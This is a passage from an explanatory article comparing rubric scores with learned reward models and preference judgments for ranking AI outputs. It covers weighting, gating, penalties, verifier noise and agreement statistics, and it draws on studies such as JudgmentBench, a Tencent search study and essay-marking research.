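where p is the estimated probability that the output meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. They set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. Suppose correct calculations are a strong prerequisite for clarity, since a clear account of wrong numbers is worth little, and treat the calculation results as probabilities. A's clarity result falls from 0.5 to 0.42 and B's from 0.9 to 0.61. The totals become 0.73 for A and 0.68 for B, so A wins and B still gets credit for its memo.

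Lv and colleagues trained two small models with a plain sum, hard gates and soft gates in turn. The first model averaged 66.4 across three benchmarks with the plain sum, 64.0 with hard gates and 72.6 with soft gates, and the second model showed the same pattern. They argue that hard gates do badly because verifiers' verdicts are noisy.

A penalty can be written as a reward for avoiding the mistake. The analyst could add "the memo quotes a price with no source" at −0.2, or "the memo quotes no price without a source" at +0.2. Xie and colleagues convert penalties to the second form. Unless the formula raises negative scores to 0, the second score is always the first plus 0.2, divided by 1.2, so the two versions rank outputs identically. But an empty memo gets 0 from the first version and 0.17 from the second, which credits it for quoting no unsourced price. Lv and colleagues' method can also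 link a criterion to the condition that makes it relevant, so the credit for sourcing would count only if the memo quotes prices.

### When a criterion counts for more than its weight

The formula treats a result of 0.7 as meaning the same thing for every criterion, but a verifier may give results near 0 or 1 for one criterion and closer to the middle for another. Suppose it gives clear memos 0.9 on average and unclear ones 0.1, while correct calculations average 0.7 and incorrect ones 0.4. Making the memo clear then raises a study's total by an average of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, while correcting the calculations raises it by only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, even though the calculations have the larger weight.

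*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) defines a criterion's gain as the difference between the verifier's average result when the criterion is met and when it is unmet. A criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain. Gains vary widely when the verifier's results are differences between log-probabilities, which have no upper limit. With one small model as the verifier, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

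Rescaling every criterion to the same gain looks like the obvious remedy. Fan and colleagues tried it, using the correct answers to measure the gains, and rankings got worse. The share of answer sets in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, and from 14.9% to 12.4% on a harder one. To explain this, they split the difference between two outputs' scores into three parts:

score difference = base signal + gain imbalance + residual

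The base signal is what the score difference between two outputs would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it favours the output that meets more criteria. The gain imbalance favours the output that meets the high-gain criteria, which helps when that output is the better one, as it often is. The residual is the verifier's noise. Rescaling removes the imbalance but divides each criterion's noise by its gain, which magnifies the noise on the criteria where the verifier was least decisive.

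The paper's own remedy leaves the gains unchanged and limits extreme results. For each set of outputs, the method finds a typical low result and a typical high one, then moves any result outside that range to the nearest edge. This raised the share of perfect orderings from 75.3% to 77.2% on the first dataset and from 14.9% to 16.1% on the second. With a stronger verifier, the second figure rose from 37.0% to 42.1%. In both datasets, models supplied the correct answers, and the correct order ranked outputs by the number of criteria they met. The results therefore show how faithfully a score follows its rubric, but the rubric could still be a poor guide to what a stakeholder wants.

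In a further test, Fan and colleagues defined the correct order by a weighted total in which mandatory criteria counted three times as much as the rest. Scoring with those same weights gave more perfect orderings than equal weights in only four of ten settings, and fewer in four others.

### From criterion scores to preferences

Criterion scores always imply either a preference or a tie. The results in the table work out to 0.75 for A and 0.77 for B, so B ranks higher. A developer can therefore use rubric scores to produce preference pairs for training a reward model.

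Someone who learns only that B beat A can't tell whether B had the clearer memo, the better arithmetic or both. Knowing the total isn't enough either, because a third study with complete files, 0.9 for calculations and 0.4 for clarity would also score 0.77. A scorer can therefore get the preference right while getting some of the criteria wrong. When Xie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, it agreed with people on 91% of criteria by weight and on 96% of preferences between two answers.

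A preference is more informative when the criterion scores are already known. If the head of strategy reads both studies and prefers A, an analyst who trusts the verdicts in the table can conclude that the head of strategy either cares more than twice as much about calculations as about clarity, or cares about something the rubric leaves out.

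## When will the two rank outputs in the same order?

A rubric and a learned utility estimator can give the five heat-pump studies very different scores and still lead the head of strategy to the same choice. How closely the scores have to match depends on how she uses them.

### How much agreement each use needs

Someone choosing one study needs only to know which is best, so a score that ranks the studies correctly is enough. Suppose a proxy score is always the cube of true utility, so that a study worth 0.9 scores 0.73 and one worth 0.5 scores 0.125. Cubing distorts the gaps between studies but keeps every pair in order. Any other function that always gives a larger output for a larger input also preserves the order. Economists call a utility scale ordinal if only its order has meaning.

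When training uses average scores, a proxy that ranks individual outputs correctly is not enough. Suppose one worker always delivers studies worth 0.5, while another delivers studies worth 0 or 0.9 with equal chance. The steady worker has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.45. But if the proxy is the cube of true utility, the steady worker averages 0.125 and the erratic one 0.36, so training would favour erratic work. A proxy is certain to rank workers by their true averages only if it equals true utility multiplied by a positive constant, possibly with another constant added. The added constant can differ between tasks without harm if the training algorithm compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. Multiplying by a larger constant on some tasks gives those tasks more influence.

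Developers can also train on order alone. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) rewards each attempt by the share of other attempts at the same task that it beats. Cubing the scores leaves this reward unchanged, so a rubric and an estimator that agree on the order would train a worker the same way. But the reward doesn't reflect how much better the winner was. If the erratic worker reached 0.9 in 55% of its attempts, it would win most comparisons with the steady worker, although its average would still be lower, at 0.495.

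When outputs are judged against a pass mark, the two scores must match in level as well as order. If the head of strategy accepts anything worth 0.7 or more, she should accept a study worth 0.8, but she would reject it if she went by its cubed score of 0.51. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, raises a related objection to grading by comparison, that a script's rank doesn't provide a grade that still holds when the other scripts change.

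Two scorers rank outputs in the same order whenever both match the stakeholder's own ranking. They can also agree because they share a mistake. For example, if both favour long memos, they will both rank a long memo above a short one even when the stakeholder wants short ones.

### Criteria that the rubric leaves out

In the earlier example, study A scored 0.75 and study B 0.77 on files, calculations and clarity. Suppose the head of strategy also wants the memo to state how uncertain its estimate is, and only A's does. The rubric has no criterion for this, so B still comes first. Adding one with any weight above 0.02 would put A ahead. An estimator trained on her comparisons might already favour A, because it can learn from a feature nobody has named, as long as the studies she compared differed in it.

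Some omissions are hard to avoid because, as *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of rubrics with preference judgments, points out, experienced evaluators recognise qualities they find difficult to list. According to Chen and colleagues, language models that write rubrics tend to favour surface features such as format and length and neglect unstated requirements such as feasibility. They cite a test on 1,147 difficult comparisons in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones raised accuracy by an average of 27%. Missing criteria also cause ties among the best outputs, because two studies that meet every criterion both score 1 even if the stakeholder clearly prefers one.

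A rubric can also include criteria that the stakeholder overlooks. *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people comparing options on many criteria attend to only some of them. Its method searches for the smallest sets of criteria that can reproduce a person's overall choices, and several sets may fit. If the head of strategy compared studies in a hurry and never opened the spreadsheets, an estimator trained on her choices would give little weight to arithmetic. A rubric that checks the arithmetic would then rank the studies differently, and its ranking might be closer to what she would want after a careful reading.

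Chen and colleagues also cite a theorem that seems to rule out complete coverage. In their account, for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward has zero correlation with the rubric. They add that the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more diverse.

The theorem, from Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) in *CARMO*, shows less than that. The proof treats each criterion as a list of its results on every possible output. A weighted sum of n such lists, plus a constant, has only n + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can produce only a limited family of scores. If there are infinitely many possible outputs, there is always a utility that is uncorrelated with every score in the family. For example, suppose short, medium and long memos are equally common and the reader values only medium ones. Her utility then has zero correlation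 with length, so a criterion that rewards or penalises length is useless. A criterion that checks for medium length would match her utility perfectly.

The proof fixes the criteria first and then constructs a utility they miss, which need not resemble anyone's preferences. The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a utility is, so it doesn't support the claim that alignment becomes ever less likely as tasks become more diverse. Nor does it favour learned estimators, because the same construction produces a utility uncorrelated with any fixed scorer, including a trained reward model. It also counts against the remedy that Gupta and colleagues propose, having a language model generate new criteria for each task. The theorem doesn't apply to a choice among five studies, because four criteria whose results vary independently can, with suitable weights and a constant, reproduce any five utilities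 exactly. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how they perform in practice.

### When quality doesn't add up

A weighted sum also assumes that improving one criterion is worth the same amount whatever the other results are. Preferences fit such a formula only if they satisfy preferential independence, which means that when two studies have the same results on some criteria, the stakeholder's choice between them does not depend on what those shared results are.

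Suppose two studies have equally good calculations, but one has a clear memo with few sources and the other a dense memo with full sources. The head of strategy prefers the clear memo if the calculations are right, because the board can use it immediately, and the well-sourced one if they are wrong, because an analyst can redo the numbers. A rubric with fixed weights can't reproduce both choices, because the calculations add the same amount to each study's total and so can't change which total is higher.

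Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, proved a result in the other direction. Suppose at least three criteria matter to a person, and her preferences are complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps. If every group of criteria is preferentially independent of the rest, there is a score of the form

V = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

that ranks all outputs as she does. Here x₁ is the result on the first criterion and v₁ is a function that converts it into value. With 20 criteria there are about a million groups to check. But Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explain in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* that checking 19 suitably chosen pairs is enough.

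Each function in Debreu's formula can be a curve, whereas a rubric uses straight lines, multiplying each result by a weight. This difference alone can reverse an order. If two criteria have equal weights, a study with results of 0.2 and 1.0 averages 0.6 and a study with 0.5 on both averages 0.5, so the rubric ranks the first higher. But if true utility is the product of the two results, the first is worth 0.20 and the second 0.25. The product satisfies preferential independence as long as both results are above zero, because its logarithm is a sum. The rubric gets the order wrong only because it adds the raw results, and adding their logarithms would correct it. Yes/no criteria avoid this problem because a straight line can fit any two values, but for them independence no longer guarantees that suitable weights exist.

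Taking logarithms isn't enough when training uses averages. Suppose half of one worker's studies meet both criteria and half meet neither, while another worker's studies each meet exactly one. An equal-weight sum gives both workers an average score of 0.5. If a study is useful only when it meets both criteria, the first worker's average usefulness is 0.5 and the second's is 0. For a sum to rank such workers correctly, the stakeholder must care only about how often each criterion is met, not about which are met together. Decision theorists call this condition additive independence, which is stronger than preferential independence.

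Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, assumed only that a better result on a criterion never lowers the overall score. They proved that for some such preferences, even the best-fitting linear formula has an expected squared error within a constant factor of that of random guessing. The result also covers formulas that rescale each criterion and include products of criteria. For some preferences, any formula that rescales the criteria and then adds them also puts at least a fixed share of all pairs in the wrong order, however many criteria there are.

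Both proofs rely on patterns of preference that such formulas can't reproduce. For example, a linear formula that ranks results of (1, 2) above (2, 1) must give the second criterion more weight, so it must also rank (2, 3) above (3, 2), but a person might not. The proofs concern worst cases and don't show how common such preferences are.

A third result in the paper affects anyone who infers weights from past judgments. Suppose a study is worth 1 if its calculations are correct and its memo is clear, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally. If the data contain 30 studies with correct calculations and an unclear memo, but only 10 with incorrect calculations and a clear memo, a linear fit without a constant term gives clarity three times the weight of correctness. The difference comes entirely from the mix of studies in the data.

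Kitch and Shah also tested real judgments, where the damage was smaller. They used four sets of Tripadvisor hotel reviews, each with an overall rating and ratings on six criteria. A flexible formula predicted the overall rating with 8% to 12% less squared error than a linear one. Most of the remaining error was variation that no formula based on the six ratings could remove. The learned curves were still nonlinear. A very low rating on one criterion lowered the overall rating sharply, while excellent service or location did little to raise the overall rating of an otherwise average stay.

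Kitch and Shah found a different pattern in 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers rated soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. One more point on a criterion added about 0.4 points to the overall score when the other two were rated 1 or 2, but about 1.2 points when they were rated 3 or 4. Of the versions of their formula they fitted to these reviews, the fully linear one had the largest error on held-out reviews. A weighted sum might still rank the papers well, because the same pattern would appear if reviewers added up the criteria and then stretched the top of the overall scale.

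### How much the weights matter

Even when a sum is the right form, nobody knows the exact weights, but this often matters less than people expect. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed studies that compared simple formulas with experts at tasks such as predicting students' grades. Formulas that put the variables on a common scale and weighted them equally generally predicted better than the experts' overall judgments, and often nearly as well as formulas with fitted weights. People still had to choose relevant variables and know whether higher or lower values of each were better.

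Suppose the right weights for files, calculations and clarity are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, but an analyst weights them equally. If scores on the three criteria are independent and have equal variance across studies, the correlation between the two totals is 0.94. If studies that score well on one criterion tend to score well on the others, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of criteria, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.98.

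Different weights can produce very different rankings when criteria trade off against each other. Suppose one analyst weights two criteria 0.7 and 0.3, while another uses 0.3 and 0.7. If the criteria have a correlation of 0.8, the analysts' totals have a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the totals falls to 0.72 if the criteria are independent, and to −0.18 if the criteria have a correlation of −0.8. In that last case, the analysts disagree more often than they agree about which of two outputs is better. Such trade-offs are plausible among strong studies of limited length, where more detail leaves less room for explanation. The choice of weights also determines the order of outputs that are close in quality, such as A and B.

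*CriterAlign* (2026), a study of how well judges predict people's preferences between pieces of code, found only a small benefit from weights. A rubric with equal weights predicted 47.5% of preferences correctly, and one with weights from a language model predicted 49.6%. A different rubric method, in which the judge compared the two pieces of code directly on each criterion, reached 61.8%. To get better weights, *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) proposes having a language model pick the more important criterion in every pair, with each pair presented in both orders. If the choice changes with the order, the method treats the two criteria as equally important. It then converts the results into weights, so the model never has to estimate how much more one criterion matters.

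Dropping criteria is riskier than weighting them roughly. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested how many criteria a developer could leave unjudged during training to save money. When the researchers skipped criteria at random, they could omit only about 9% and still keep a correlation of 0.95 with the full rubric's training signal.

### Errors in the verdicts

Verifiers' mistakes have little effect on the order if they affect all outputs equally. Suppose a verifier gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on every yes/no criterion, whether or not the output meets it. On average, score differences then shrink to 80% of their true size but keep the same sign.

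Mistakes that favour one output are more serious. With a weight of 0.6 for calculations and 0.2 each for files and clarity, A scores 0.78 and B 0.74. If B's clear memo leads the verifier to raise B's calculation result from 0.6 to 0.7, B scores 0.80 and comes first. This is the halo effect, and *JudgmentBench* notes that it affects human raters too. An estimator trained on the choices of readers who were swayed by clear writing could make the same mistake, and both scorers would then wrongly rank B first.

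### What the estimator has learned from

An estimator's ranking depends on the comparisons in its training data. Suppose human analysts wrote all the studies in that data, and the studies with more sources were usually better researched. The estimator may then give a high score to an agent's study that cites forty irrelevant pages. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A model trained on a reward that associates bullet points with thoroughness responds with a superficial outline. A rubric with a criterion for analysis would give that outline a low score.

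The preferences also have to come from people who share the standards the rubric describes. An estimator trained only on executives' choices may learn their order perfectly and still rank outputs differently from a rubric that accurately describes an analyst's standards. Mixing executives' and analysts' choices in the training data introduces the problem of hidden context.

Even the right people may not supply enough comparisons for the estimator to learn about minor criteria. Motwani and colleagues call this criterion dilution. They compare a judge who looks at one criterion with a judge who gives a single verdict on the whole output, and model both with the Bradley–Terry formula. Their theorem uses Fisher information, which measures how much one verdict helps to pin down an unknown quantity. Here the quantity is the difference between two outputs on a chosen criterion. The ratio of the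 information in the overall verdict to that in the single-criterion verdict is

α² · p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

where α is the criterion's weight in the overall judgment, and p and q are the probabilities that the overall judge and the single-criterion judge prefer the first output.

When both comparisons are close, an overall verdict carries about α² times as much information about a criterion of weight α as a verdict on that criterion alone. Clarity has a weight of 0.3, so a developer would need about 11 overall verdicts to learn as much about clarity as from one verdict on clarity alone. With 20 equally weighted criteria, the number rises to 400 for each criterion. An estimator trained on a modest number of overall comparisons may therefore miss a minor criterion, and would then disagree with the rubric about outputs that differ mainly on that criterion.

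On the theorem's own assumptions, if the comparisons are close, 20 overall verdicts estimate the total difference between two outputs as precisely as one verdict on each of 20 equally weighted criteria. The theorem therefore doesn't show that holistic judgments rank outputs less accurately. The only information the overall verdicts leave out is which criteria produced the difference. The theorem also assumes that the judge is as sensitive to differences in overall quality as to differences on one criterion. A judge who finds it hard to weigh 20 things at once would give less accurate overall verdicts, while one who can't separate clarity from accuracy would give less accurate verdicts on individual criteria.

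### Close calls

Two scorers that both aim to measure true utility can still rank outputs differently because their scores are noisy. Suppose two studies differ in true utility by 0.02, and each scorer's scores are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.03. Each scorer then ranks the better study first only 68% of the time. If their errors are independent, the two scorers agree 57% of the time, compared with 50% if both ranked at random. With a true difference of 0.10, each scorer is right 99% of the time and they agree 98% of the time.

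Noise in people's judgments also limits how well any scorer can match them. The experts in GDPval agreed with each other about 71% of the time. If they were equally accurate, made independent errors and never declared a tie, each was right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect scorer would have matched a single expert in only about 82% of comparisons.

### How often imperfect scorers agree

In practice, the conditions above hold only partly, and two scorers agree on some pairs and not on others. If their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of r, the chance that they put a random pair in the same order is

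1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be understood geometrically. Each scorer gives a pair of outputs a score difference, and the two differences behave like a random point's positions along two axes that meet at an angle whose cosine is the correlation r. The scorers disagree when one position is positive and the other is negative. The probability of this is the angle divided by 180°. If r is 0.5, the angle is 60°, so the scorers disagree on a third of pairs.

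The correlation r also determines how much a developer can expect to gain on one score by selecting outputs with the other. The best of eight random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If a developer picks the best of eight outputs by one score, the expected gain on the other is r × 1.42 standard deviations.

| Correlation between the scores | Pairs in the same order | Gain on the other score from picking the best of 8 (standard deviations) |
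|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 1.35 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.42 |

If the two scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8, the scorers disagree about the order of roughly one pair of outputs in five. Many of these disagreements are about outputs that are nearly equal, and selecting outputs by one score still achieves 80% of the improvement in the other score that selecting by that other score would. The relationship may be weaker among the highest-scoring outputs, because they are the most likely to have benefited from a scorer's errors. Training can also push an agent towards outputs on which the two scores disagree.

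The correlation must be calculated from outputs for the same task. Suppose half the variation in each score reflects the task's difficulty, on which the two scorers agree perfectly. If their scores for different attempts at the same task are unrelated, the overall correlation is still 0.5. The table would predict a gain of 0.71 standard deviations from picking the best of eight outputs, but the actual gain would be zero because all eight are attempts at the same task.

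The share of pairs in the same order can mislead too, because it counts a trivial disagreement as heavily as a serious one. Motwani and colleagues show that the expected gain from letting a judge choose between two outputs, compared with choosing at random, is

average difference in quality × judge's skill

Skill here is how far the judge's accuracy exceeds 50%, with each pair weighted by its difference in quality. Suppose half of all pairs differ by 0.02 and half by 0.40. One judge gets every large difference right and guesses on the small ones, and another does the reverse. Both are right about 75% of the time, but compared with choosing at random, the first judge's choices gain 0.10 in quality on average and the second's only 0.005.

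## Which agrees better with expert judgment?

When lawyers judged legal work by both methods, they detected intended differences in quality better when they compared two outputs than when they scored each against a rubric. But language-model judges often agree more with people when they have a rubric. Both findings can be true because a rubric may help a judge that scores one output at a time, even if comparing two outputs directly works better still.

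### Lawyers comparing and scoring the same tasks

The lawyers took part in *JudgmentBench*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Stanford, Snorkel AI and Harvey. It covers 30 legal tasks, 14 from litigation and 16 from transactions, such as drafting a closing checklist for a stock purchase. Harvey, which makes legal AI software, supplied the tasks and their rubrics, written by legal experts and reviewed by other experts. Snorkel AI, which supplies expert-labelled data, supported the project and recruited 40 of the 51 lawyers. The other 11 came from two large law firms and worked pro bono. Both companies have a commercial interest in how developers evaluate legal AI, though the result reflects poorly on Harvey's rubrics.

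Legal work like this has no answer key, so the researchers had outputs written at three levels of quality. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to make them excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. It wrote 50 versions of each task at each level. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience considered the differences realistic. GPT-5.4, as a judge, preferred excellent outputs to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good to intermediate in 67 of 100. The researchers passed over some methods that made the levels easier to tell apart because they didn't want the comparisons to be trivial.

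For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one from each level. The lawyer either chose the better output in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed, or scored each output separately against the rubric. Each lawyer alternated between these two methods from task to task. Together, the lawyers produced 1,530 preferences and 1,539 rubric scores.

The lawyers preferred the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores were higher for that output 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.7 to 18.6 percentage points. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

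The researchers also pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task to rank the three levels. They averaged the rubric scores, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons to give each level a utility. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, where 1 is a perfect ranking and random rankings average 0.

### How a modest gap becomes a large one

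The gap in rank correlation looks far larger than the gap in individual judgments because pooling cancels independent mistakes. The lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each judgment is independent and has a 66.9% chance of being right, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, compared with 64% if the chance is 54.2%. The actual results were close to this. The pooled comparisons put two levels in the right order 91% of the time, and the average rubric scores did so 57% of the time. Rank correlation also moves in large steps when there are only three levels, since swapping two neighbouring levels lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

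Russell Yang, who presented *JudgmentBench* at a Snorkel event in June 2026, pointed out that even annotators who are right 51% of the time would bring the rank correlation close to 1 if there were enough of them. By the same arithmetic, matching the reliability of 17 comparisons would take about 300 rubric judgments per pair.

That assumes the rubric favours the better output on every task. If a rubric rewards the wrong things on some task, adding more lawyers only makes the wrong order more certain. A law firm that pools many lawyers' judgments to choose between AI products can expect a result near 0.908. The 66.9% is more relevant to the head of strategy, who will judge her five heat-pump studies once.

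### How much of the result is length

The higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always choosing the longer output would have recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did by either method.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, after Claude had rewritten the weaker output in each pair to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent outputs stayed the same. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% after the rewrite.

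The researchers used a simple model to separate the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%. It also depends on the assumptions that the excellent output gains as many points from being longer as it loses from being shorter, and that the rewriting changed only length. The second assumption is doubtful, because a longer legal analysis may cover more of the issues and deserve to win more often.

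The model implies that lawyers would prefer the excellent output 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither output. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and it may also favour longer outputs.

The short judging times add to the doubt. At 300 words a minute, a lawyer can read fewer than 600 words in 1.9 minutes, yet in half the pairs the outputs differed in length by about 600 words or more. Each output appeared in two of a lawyer's three comparisons, so she didn't have to read it in full both times. But some lawyers probably skimmed, and length is easy to notice when skimming. The researchers also suggest part of the time saving may come from shortcuts like this.

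### Whether the rubrics measured the right things

On a single rubric criterion, outputs from different quality levels received the same points in about three-quarters of comparisons. When the points differed, the output from the higher level was only slightly more likely to score higher. For example, excellent outputs got more points than good ones in 13.3% of comparisons and fewer in 11.1%.

One reason may be that Harvey's criteria mostly check whether an output contains particular points. In a sample of 84 criteria from five rubrics, 80% matched one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, usually completeness. An intermediate memo can mention all the required clauses and still analyse them less well than an excellent one. Rubrics with criteria for depth of analysis might have separated the levels better. *JudgmentBench* tested only one set of rubrics, so it can't show how well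 the best possible rubrics would do.

The intended order may also differ from what experts value. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience preferred the higher-level output 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. The most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. It could also mean that senior lawyers care less about the qualities the prompt varied, or about length.

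The lawyers who compared outputs saw two at once and gave one overall verdict, while those who used rubrics saw one at a time and judged it criterion by criterion. The researchers suggest that people may find relative judgments easier, and that experienced lawyers recognise qualities they find hard to list. Their data can't separate these explanations. A third group that gave each output a single overall grade, without a rubric, would have shown which difference mattered.

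### Model graders and the effect of penalties

In a repeat of the test with eight language models as graders, all eight recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level output in 89.0% of comparisons, but its rubric scores put that output first 46.5% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 59.9% and 42.7%.

These figures measure agreement with the instructions given to Claude Opus 4.6, and a model can agree with those instructions without judging as a lawyer would. Claude Opus 4.8 may have done so well partly because it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the outputs. GPT-5.4-mini recovered the order better than the larger GPT-5.4, but surface features such as word count and the number of headings also predicted its preferences much better than they predicted GPT-5.4's.

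Penalties explain much of GPT-5.4's poor result with rubrics. On average, it awarded 9.4 points to intermediate outputs and 10.3 to excellent ones, but it deducted 1.9 points from intermediate outputs and 3.0 from excellent ones, which more than cancelled the gain. GPT-5.4's prompt required it to count every occurrence of a fault, so longer outputs probably had more chances to lose points. The table shows how often the pooled judgments put two levels in the right order across the 30 tasks.

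| Levels | Lawyers, comparing | Lawyers, rubric | GPT-5.4, comparing | GPT-5.4, rubric | GPT-5.4, rubric without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and intermediate | 93% | 60% | 87% | 50% | 73% |
| Excellent and good | 83% | 53% | 57% | 23% | 57% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 97% | 57% | 70% | 37% | 83% |

Without penalties, GPT-5.4's rubric scores were right 71% of the time on average, the same as its comparisons, so the scores' disadvantage on this measure came from how the rubric subtracted points. Removing penalties made little difference to the lawyers' scores, whose accuracy rose by at most about seven percentage points on any pair of levels.

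This doesn't show that rubrics should ignore errors, because a score that only adds points for coverage tends to favour longer outputs, and the longer outputs here were almost always labelled better.

### When a rubric helps a judge

*From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, found that a language-model judge agreed with people much more often when it had a rubric. Tencent's Yuanbao Search selects a small set of web documents from which a language model writes an answer. For 2,000 pairs of these document sets, people chose the better set and the judge scored both. The judge's scores agreed with people's choices on 68.7% of pairs without a rubric and 79.3% with one.

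Three language models searched the web and answered the query, and their answers were turned into a shared list of criteria. A language model then read the 15 top-ranked documents and made the criteria more specific. For a question about a new tablet, for example, "performance" might become a particular speed gain over the previous model. Criteria for faults subtracted points. Lu and colleagues removed one component at a time to see what each contributed.

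| Rubric given to the judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| All criteria weighted equally | 79.0% |
| Criteria drawn from one model's answer | 77.7% |
| No specific criteria based on the documents | 74.3% |
| No criteria for faults | 72.8% |
| No rubric | 68.7% |

The weights hardly mattered, which fits the earlier evidence that a sensible choice of criteria matters more than exact weights. Specific criteria mattered much more. Harvey's experts wrote their rubrics without seeing the outputs the rubrics would be used to compare, whereas Tencent's rubrics drew on the documents available for selection. That may be one reason Tencent's rubrics produced more useful differences.

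The criteria for faults, which had hurt GPT-5.4's scores on legal work, were the most valuable component here. The scoring rules may explain the difference. Tencent's judge deducts points if any document in the set has the fault, while GPT-5.4 multiplied the deduction by the number of times the fault occurred.

The rubric gave the judge facts that three other models had found on the web, which the judge without a rubric lacked, so the 10.6-point gain doesn't come only from splitting a judgment into criteria. Lu and colleagues also had the judge score each set, and did not test a judge that picked the better of two sets.

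In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested both changes together. They collected 6,423 pairs of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties and had native speakers rate each answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities, such as fluency or a locally appropriate tone. Eight language models graded the 1,766 pairs in the test set. The models saw either one answer or both, and either a rubric or only the numbers 1 to 5. The rubrics were grading scales that described what each grade meant for the quality in question, not lists of weighted criteria.

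Even when a model saw both answers, it gave each one a grade and did not have to name a winner. Whitehouse and colleagues inferred a win, loss or tie from the two grades and checked it against people's ratings. Averaging their results across the eight models gives:

| | One answer at a time | Both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 39.1% | 55.8% |
| Rubric | 41.5% | 56.8% |

The rubrics raised accuracy by about 2.5 points when the models saw one answer and by about 1 point when they saw both. Seeing both answers added more than 15 points, with or without a rubric, and helped more than seeing three graded examples from other prompts. The second answer seems to give the models a reference point, which leaves less for the rubric to add.

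Some of the 15 points may come from fewer ties. If a model scores two answers in separate calls and gives both a 4, the tie counts as an error when people preferred one. A model that sees both answers together can give the better one a 5. The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may gain less from either kind of help.

### What examiners have learned from marking essays

Education researchers have compared the two methods for much longer, under the names comparative judgment and marking. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher asked why comparison works. They used 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam that students in England usually take at 16. One group of examiners had compared pairs of the essays, and another group of 17 had marked them all.

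For each pair of essays that the first group had compared, Benton and Gallacher looked up which essay one of the 17 markers had given the higher mark, and treated that as the marker's choice. They turned these artificial comparisons into scores with the same kind of statistical model that they used for the real ones. They then calculated how well each set of scores predicted the students' results in other English assessments. The scores from the artificial comparisons predicted those results at least as well as the scores from the real ones.

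The benefit of comparing these essays came from combining many judgments of each one and from correcting statistically for strict and lenient examiners. Seeing two essays side by side did not itself improve examiners' judgment. The real comparisons took about as much time as having three examiners mark each essay, but predicted other results only about as well as two examiners' marks did. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues) also found that the number of comparisons affected reliability across 49 assessments.

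For the lawyers, however, comparing was better even when each method got one judgment per pair. The type of scoring may explain the difference. Examiners gave graded marks for broad qualities of an essay, so a marker who thought one essay was better could usually show it in the marks. A lawyer whose rubric gives points for mentioning a particular clause has to give two memos the same points if both mention it, even if one explains it far better.

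In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) tested a simpler way to mark. Under the usual mark scheme, examiners choose a level for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy, then an exact mark within each level. Under the simplified scheme, they choose only the levels, so several examiners can mark each essay in the time one used to take. Ten examiners used the simplified scheme on a set of 150 essays, and each essay was marked by five of them. The same ten and five others compared pairs of essays from a second set of 150. The table shows how well the scores correlated with the same students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

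| Method | Judgments per essay | Correlation with the other essay | Examiner hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mark scheme | 1 | 0.60–0.64 | 149 |
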